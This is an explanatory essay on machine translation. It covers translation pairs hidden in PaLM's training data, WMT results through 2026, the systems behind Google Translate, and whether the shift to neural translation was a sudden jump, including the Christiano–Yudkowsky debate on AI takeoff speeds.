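GPT-2's translation score was low, but it was surprising that the model could translate at all, because OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text, including some sentences quoted next to their English translations, so the model had seen examples of translation.

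### How much translation was in the training data?

A language model that can translate without any training on translation demonstrates model transfer. But if its training text contained millions of translated sentences, it has had something close to the supervised training of 2014, although nobody arranged it. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied this possibility in PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, trained on 780 billion tokens.

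They first used a program that labels the language of each word to find documents, or parts of documents, that contained English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of the data. In a sample of 100 English–French cases, only 20 contained translations. Others mixed the languages in conversation, cited foreign titles, or came from web pages where unrelated texts appeared together.

To find the translations automatically, Briakou and colleagues used a network that turns sentences into vectors and gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They then matched the sentences with the closest vectors within each document. The search found over 30 million translation pairs, in 0.34% of the documents. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only pairs that included English and could not detect translated words or phrases within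 a sentence.

The French–English pairs in PaLM's training data were good enough to train a dedicated translator. Briakou and colleagues trained a Transformer from scratch on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. Training on the same number of WMT pairs gave 38.1, and training on all 40.8 million WMT pairs gave 42.0. The set from PaLM's data was about a quarter the size of the parallel corpus behind Google's 2014 system.

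PaLM's behaviour also reflected these documents. When translating out of English with no examples in the prompt, PaLM wrote in the wrong language about 31% of the time if the prompt named the languages in English, as in "French:". Many translations in the training data carried labels in their own language, such as "Français:". Using these native-language labels in the prompt reduced the share to 3% and raised the average score by 14 points on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences. Once the prompt contained five example translations, the choice of label made no difference.

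None of this shows that PaLM needed the translations. Retraining it without them would have been very expensive, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions. They removed the translations, then all other bilingual text, then everything that was not English, each time replacing what they removed with other text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

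| Removed from the training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them lowered the small model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than a tenth. With five examples in the prompt, removing the translations lowered the small model's score by 5.9 points and the larger model's by 3.0. The paper's other five-example scores for translation into English are less reliable because two of its columns are identical in every row, probably through a copying error.

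Part of the larger model's score of 17.3 after training on English alone has a simpler explanation than transfer between languages. The language labels were imperfect, so some foreign text stayed in the training data, and the ability to translate was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet, which share many words and names with English. Translation out of English depended much more on foreign text. With five examples, the larger model's score in the same four languages fell from 47.7 to 25.8 chrF when it had trained only on English.

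So accidental supervision explains much of a small model's ability to translate, but less of a larger model's. The trend may not continue up to PaLM's size, because two model sizes are too few to extrapolate from and the larger model was probably undertrained.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) provides newer but less direct evidence. The team extended its translation models from 38 languages to 102 and tested them on 64 of the less widely used ones. For translation between these languages and Chinese, the smallest model's score rose from 24 to 73 out of 100, and the largest model's from 64 to 92. The largest model again did better without direct training on these languages, and both gained a lot from it. The two generations also differ in other ways, so the added data may not account for the whole gain.

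Studying current systems cannot settle the question, because their developers now deliberately train them on translations. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Cohere model on general instructions and translation, then on selected synthetic translations. Finally, they trained it on preferences and rewards. The synthetic translations alone raised the model's score from 71.3 to 76.2.

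In 2014, each task needed its own network, whereas in 2026 a single language model uses the same weights to translate between dozens of languages, write programs and answer questions. This is still not model transfer in the strict sense, because the model's training included translation.

### Who wins the contests now

WMT has broadened its contest from news to other kinds of text, and its organisers now also test language models that nobody has entered. In 2023, professional raters put GPT-4 among the best systems in several translation directions, but dedicated translators matched or beat it in others. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. Unbabel's Tower, a language model given further training on translation, also did well. Both fell behind in 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won most often and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came second. The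 commercial online translators, which WMT lists under code names, scored below the language models in every direction that year.

The 2026 contest had 23 translation directions. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 561,481 errors that human raters marked in the output of 48 systems. Many entries combined several language-model calls. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model wrote a series of translations, each meant to improve on the last. Language models then compared the translations in pairs, and the one with the most votes was selected.

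Language models are also used to evaluate translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the 2026 systems this way in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. GPT-5.5 was consistently near the top, along with Wayfinder and Lumen, which their developers had prepared for the contest. Small open models came last. The researchers acknowledged that a language model may penalise the freer choices of people who translate from scratch, so its ranking is no substitute for a human one.

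Tencent's tests compare general models with dedicated ones more directly. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four collections of texts. Tencent's own measure averages the scores given by two language models, and GEMBA is an older measure that used a third model. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before translating.

| System | Type | Tencent's measure | GEMBA |
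|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | general | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | general | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | general | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | dedicated | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | general | 84.27 | 78.98 |
| Hy-MT3, smallest version | dedicated | 75.05 | 71.66 |
| iFlytek Translator | online service | 73.26 | 69.21 |
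| Microsoft Translator | online service | 71.09 | 69.91 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first in the first column, but it was also one of the two judges used there. Under GEMBA's judge, it ranked below GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The small differences at the top therefore mean little, but on both measures general models with reasoning ranked above Hy-MT3, which ranked above the online services.

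Dedicated models now compete mainly on cost. The largest Hy-MT3 uses only three billion of its weights for each unit of text, yet it outscored every general model that Tencent tested without reasoning. It is particularly strong at translating between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, where it scored 83.85, compared with 70.72 for DeepSeek without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher still, at 92.12.

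Older methods remain in use for languages with very little text. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new contests from English into Ladin and Ligurian, spoken mostly in northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in northern Scandinavia. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists a rule-based system for English and Northern Sámi, built from existing dictionaries and translation rules. Tencent left all three languages out of its tests.

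General models can also be given example translations in the prompt. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system for eleven such languages that searched a collection of translated sentences for ones similar to the input and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. The system got the best BLEU score in nine of 19 contest tasks without any further training of the model. It still needed parallel text, but only when translating.

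Neural translators still often mistranslate or omit text. In 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of translations by the previous Hy-MT model had at least one accuracy error, and 21% omitted or added something. Tencent reports that Hy-MT3 reduced the share with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%.

### What runs Google Translate

Google Translate now uses both a general language model and an older translator. In September 2026, the Japanese technology blogger 石井 (2026) found in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that the Android app let users in Japan choose between an "advanced" model, Gemini, and a "classic" one. The iPhone app and the website did not yet offer this choice.

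How far Google Translate trails the newest models depends on the measure. In Cohere's tests, it scored 68.2 on GEMBA, against 83.6 for Cohere's North Small Translate and 81.4 for the newest system from the translation company DeepL. On the learned metric xCOMET and a different set of texts, the three systems scored 80.8, 80.6 and 81.8 respectively. Cohere had used GEMBA to select its training translations, which probably helped its model on that measure. On following a customer's list of required terms, Google Translate scored 38.1, against 89.7 for Cohere's model.

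Google now uses a version of Gemini 4 to translate live speech. Blake (2026) reported in *Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4* that it launched on 2 December 2026 for more than 70 languages. According to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), the first translated audio arrives after 1.83 seconds in Google's tests, down from 3.20 with the previous model. Later in a speech, however, the new model takes longer on average to deliver the translation of each word.

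## Whether neural translation was a sudden jump

The switch to neural translation did not produce a sudden jump in BLEU scores. The best English–French systems of 2014 to 2017 improved no faster than phrase-based systems had before them. But people's ratings of Google's translations rose about as much when a neural system replaced the phrase-based one as they had over the previous ten years. Estimates of the gain based on computing power range from none to a factor of more than 300.

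### How to measure a jump

A jump is progress well above what the earlier trend on a stated measure would predict. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology by the research group AI Impacts, expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

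AI Impacts examined 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The two AI trends in the collection, image recognition and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, had no jump of that size. For image recognition, however, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that many people regard as a breakthrough.

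### English–French scores in order of date

These are BLEU scores on the WMT'14 English–French test set. Most of the later scores come from the comparison by Vaswani and colleagues. The last comes from *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), which trained a large Transformer on many GPUs at once.

| Date | System | One model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Edinburgh, phrase-based | 37.0 | |
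| September 2014 | Google's first LSTM system | 30.59 | 34.81 |
| October 2014 | The same design with unknown words replaced | | 37.5 |
| June 2016 | Baidu's deep LSTM system | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| September 2016 | Google's eight-layer LSTM system | 39.92 | 41.16 |
| May 2017 | Facebook's ConvS2S | 40.46 | 41.29 |
| June 2017 | Transformer, large version | 41.8 or 41.0 | |
| June 2018 | Transformer, large version, trained on more GPUs | 43.2 | |

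In 2010, Koehn's group gained 2.16 points in a year on an unchanged test set. If the best phrase-based system had improved at that pace from 37.0, it would have reached about 42.4 by September 2016 and 44.0 by June 2017. The neural systems scored slightly below these projections on both dates. On English–German, the best score rose from 20.67 in 2014 to 28.4 in June 2017. That is about 2.4 points a year, slightly faster than the 2010 pace.

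Koehn's figure is weak evidence of a trend, since it is one group's average over several language pairs, and a strong English–French system may have been improving more slowly by 2014. But only a very slow pace would change the conclusion. At half a point a year, Google's 2016 ensemble would be about six years ahead of the trend. It would be ten years ahead only if phrase-based systems had been gaining a third of a point a year or less.

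A better objection is that BLEU could hardly have shown a ten-year jump. At 2.16 points a year, such a jump would have required a score of about 64 in September 2016, nearly twice what a human translator scored in the original BLEU experiments. When a measure has a practical ceiling and the field is already improving quickly, almost no improvement can equal many years of progress.

Small differences in the table also mean little. The output that scored 43.2 in 2018 scored 41.4 under SacreBLEU, a standardised scoring program. That 1.8-point difference is larger than the one between Google's ensemble and the Transformer.

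The rate of improvement did change. Neural ensembles started two points below the best phrase-based system and then gained more than six points in two years. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in land speed records, which rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-powered car and by 164 a year afterwards. Someone extrapolating BLEU scores in early 2014 could have predicted the 2016 scores fairly well without expecting a different method to produce them.

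### What users saw

In Google's internal test of March 2016, the neural system gained seven BLEU points, a little over three years' progress at Koehn's pace. In human ratings, the gain was about as large as the old system's whole gain since its launch in 2006. That is roughly ten years' progress, just enough for AI Impacts to count it as a sudden jump.

When Google launched neural Chinese-to-English translation in late September 2016, the step was so large partly because most users received all the progress made in the two years since the first LSTM translator at once. Google had also stopped improving the old system six months before the switch.

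The change was also abrupt for researchers, since most WMT teams switched to neural systems within about a year. Adoption can be sudden even when scores rise steadily, because a small but reliable lead is enough to make every team switch.

### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, translation became a test case in a debate between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any important technology to come first and to have large effects of its own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky answers that progress may look gradual only in hindsight, once people know what to plot. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of one of their discussions, he cited AlphaGo, which added little to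 existing AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength at Go.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. Yudkowsky asked whether the Transformer would have done so in 2017. Christiano checked the original paper and conceded that it would have. By his reading, it was worth about a 100-fold increase in spending on computing for English–German and a 10-fold increase for English–French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view.

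But he did not expect it to happen again. He reasoned that a small team can make a huge improvement when few others are working on a problem. As a field becomes crowded, the easy ideas get used up and each new one is small compared with everything the field has already done. He thought the Transformer was a smaller step than AlexNet and that later steps would be smaller still. He said he would be surprised to see another tenfold gain in translation, meaning the previous best quality for a tenth of the computing power, though he added that he knew very little about the field.

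Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the Transformer's. He thought that many such ideas remained to be found, but was less sure that anyone was being paid to look for them. His view therefore allowed for another big gain but didn't require one by any particular date. A tenfold gain would have counted against Christiano's view, but a few years without one would have counted very little against Yudkowsky's.

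### How much computing power did the Transformer save?

Christiano's figures came from a quick reading of one table. Vaswani and colleagues had estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train each system from the training time, the number of GPUs and each GPU's assumed speed. Dividing an older system's estimate by the Transformer's gives how many times as much computation the older system used. The German column uses the base version of the Transformer, which beat all four older systems, and the French column uses the large version.

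| Compared with | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, one network | 7 | 6 |
| ConvS2S, one network | 3 | 7 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 23 | 52 |
| Google's LSTM system, ensemble | 55 | 48 |

The large factors come from comparing one Transformer with an ensemble. Google's ensembles used about eight times as much computing power as a single network and gained only 1.2 points on English–French and 1.7 on English–German. The English–French ensemble figures also hold only if the Transformer scored 41.8, because a score of 41.0 does not match those ensembles.

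A reader of the discussion redid the calculation in several ways and got speedups ranging from none to more than 300-fold. Dividing each system's BLEU score by its computing power gave a gain of roughly 6 to 40 times for the base Transformer and 1 to 6 times for the large one. This is a poor measure because any small network scores well on it, and the base Transformer scores about six times as high as the large one. The reader then estimated how much extra computing power each design needed to improve its BLEU score further, which gave speedups of about 5-fold for German and 100- to 300-fold for French, the reverse of Christiano's order.

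The French figure is so high because the large Transformer scored 3.7 points more than the base version with seven times the computing power, whereas Google's ensemble gained 1.2 points with eight times. But this compares making one network bigger with training more copies of it, so the result is also doubtful.

A cleaner method is to measure how much training the new system needed to match the old system's score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, got this information from the Transformer's developers. On English–French, the base version matched Google's 2014 LSTM system about a fifth of the way through training, using 61 times less computation three years later. The large version matched Google's 2016 system 68% of the way through, using 9 times less computation nine months later. The ninefold reduction is the fairest estimate of the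 Transformer's own contribution. It is above Christiano's limit of four but far below 100.

Even the ninefold gain came only partly from removing the LSTM. The Transformer came with a set of training techniques, and Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) applied these to an LSTM translator in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They gave it several attention heads, normalised the values inside each LSTM layer, and trained it with label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming too certain of any one word. They trained all their systems with the same software and data, but the scores for Google's 2016 system are from its original paper.

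| System | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system of 2016, one network | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Transformer, large version | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| Improved LSTM system | 41.00 | 28.49 |

On English–French, the improved LSTM and the large Transformer both trained for about five days and made about the same number of passes through the data. The LSTM needed slightly fewer operations per sentence (28.1 billion, against 31.2 billion for the Transformer), but it ran on 32 GPUs and the Transformer on 16. The Transformer therefore used the hardware much more efficiently than a well-tuned LSTM, but it didn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

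The comparison slightly favours the LSTM, because Chen and colleagues had most of a year to study the Transformer and borrow from it. Still, the comparison fits Christiano's description of the Transformer as an LSTM with attention from which the LSTM has been removed. Several separate improvements had accumulated, and one paper presented them together.

### Had recurrent networks stopped improving with scale?

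Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that Christiano was underrating the change. He thought the important fact was that LSTMs stopped benefiting from more computing power. He said that LSTMs with more than 100 million weights were hardly ever seen, and pointed to published curves on which Transformers kept improving while recurrent networks levelled off. Without the Transformer, he argued, OpenAI would have tried a recurrent GPT-3, got little for its money and given up. He thought this was evident from the fact that no better recurrent network had turned up.

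Christiano replied that nobody can observe what would have happened without the Transformer. Researchers would have worked on something else, and LSTMs with attention were already popular.

Gwern's claim that recurrent networks fail above a certain size is wrong for translation. Google's 2014 network had 384 million weights, and Google's largest multilingual LSTM had 650 million. The improved LSTM of 2018 had 379 million, nearly four times Gwern's limit, and it beat a Transformer of the same size.

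For language models, later evidence supports his view. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes to predict general text. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the curves gives the Transformer an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 and several hundred times at the scale of 2023. This is a long extrapolation because the largest model tested had only 29 million weights. The LSTMs also had a single layer, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

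These results can both be right. The translation LSTMs already had attention, which the plain language-model LSTMs lacked, and a translation model processes one sentence at a time, so it has to retain much less information. An advantage that grows with scale also looks small at first. In 2017 the Transformer's lead over the best single network was about one BLEU point on English–French, and its value for training very large models became clear only when people built them. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility in the discussion, asking what Christiano would make of an idea that worked only slightly better in its first demonstration and several times better a few years later. The Transformer is a good example, although the large gains came in language models before they reached translation.

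### Translation since 2021

No published result seems to show the tenfold gain that would have surprised Christiano. *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (2020), from just before the discussion, has the clearest measurement of a later idea. Its new training algorithm brought an English–French Transformer to the same accuracy in about half as many steps, but each step took 16% longer, so training time fell by about 40%. Christiano expected modest gains like this from a crowded field.

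It is weak support, because hardly anyone has run the necessary comparison since. Yudkowsky predicted this, saying that developers of expensive models were unlikely to publish the data. Translation did improve a great deal, but mainly through general language models trained with vastly more computing power. Christiano's rule is about getting the same result with less computing power, so most of that improvement does not test it.

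The takeover by general models is still a problem for his reasoning. He judged how crowded translation was by the people working on it, but the system that overtook them came from people working on something else. Even when a crowded field has few easy ideas left, outsiders may overtake it.

Reasoning is the best candidate for a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. It also raised DeepSeek's score by almost ten points in Tencent's translation tests. But the estimate is not specific to translation, and reasoning takes more computing power for every answer, so it partly shifts computation from training to use. It looks more like Yudkowsky's kind of progress than anything else since 2021, but it doesn't clearly meet Christiano's test.

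A jump today would also be harder to see. The organisers of WMT 2025 subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). *REBEAL* (2026) argues that the human reference is no longer the best translation available and that automatic metrics do not detect this. If so, a system could lose BLEU points by improving on the reference.

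### What forecasters expected

Another way to judge suddenness is by whether experts expected the change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months before Google's launch. Between 35 and 42 of them answered each of three questions about translation. The table gives the time by which their combined forecast put the chance of success at 50%.

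| Task | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text in popular languages about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual | 8 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 10 |
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one document that exists in both languages | 16.6 |

In the paper's summary, the first answer appears as a prediction that AI would outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. The question was only about matching someone unskilled at translation, which is a much lower standard.

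By that standard, the forecast was about right or slightly too cautious. In 2018, Microsoft's crowd workers could not tell its Chinese–English news translations from human ones, and by 2024 general language models were translating well across many language pairs. Nobody appears to have run the exact comparison in the question.

An accurate eight-year forecast suggests that the following years brought no great surprise. It is weaker evidence about whether the switch to neural methods was a surprise, because the researchers answered the survey after two years of neural results. A survey from 2013 would be a much better test of that.

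Google's launch does not seem to have led experts to expect human-level translation soon. Nine people forecast when it would arrive in a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their median date for a 50% chance was 2029, ten years away, and individual answers ranged from one year to 200.
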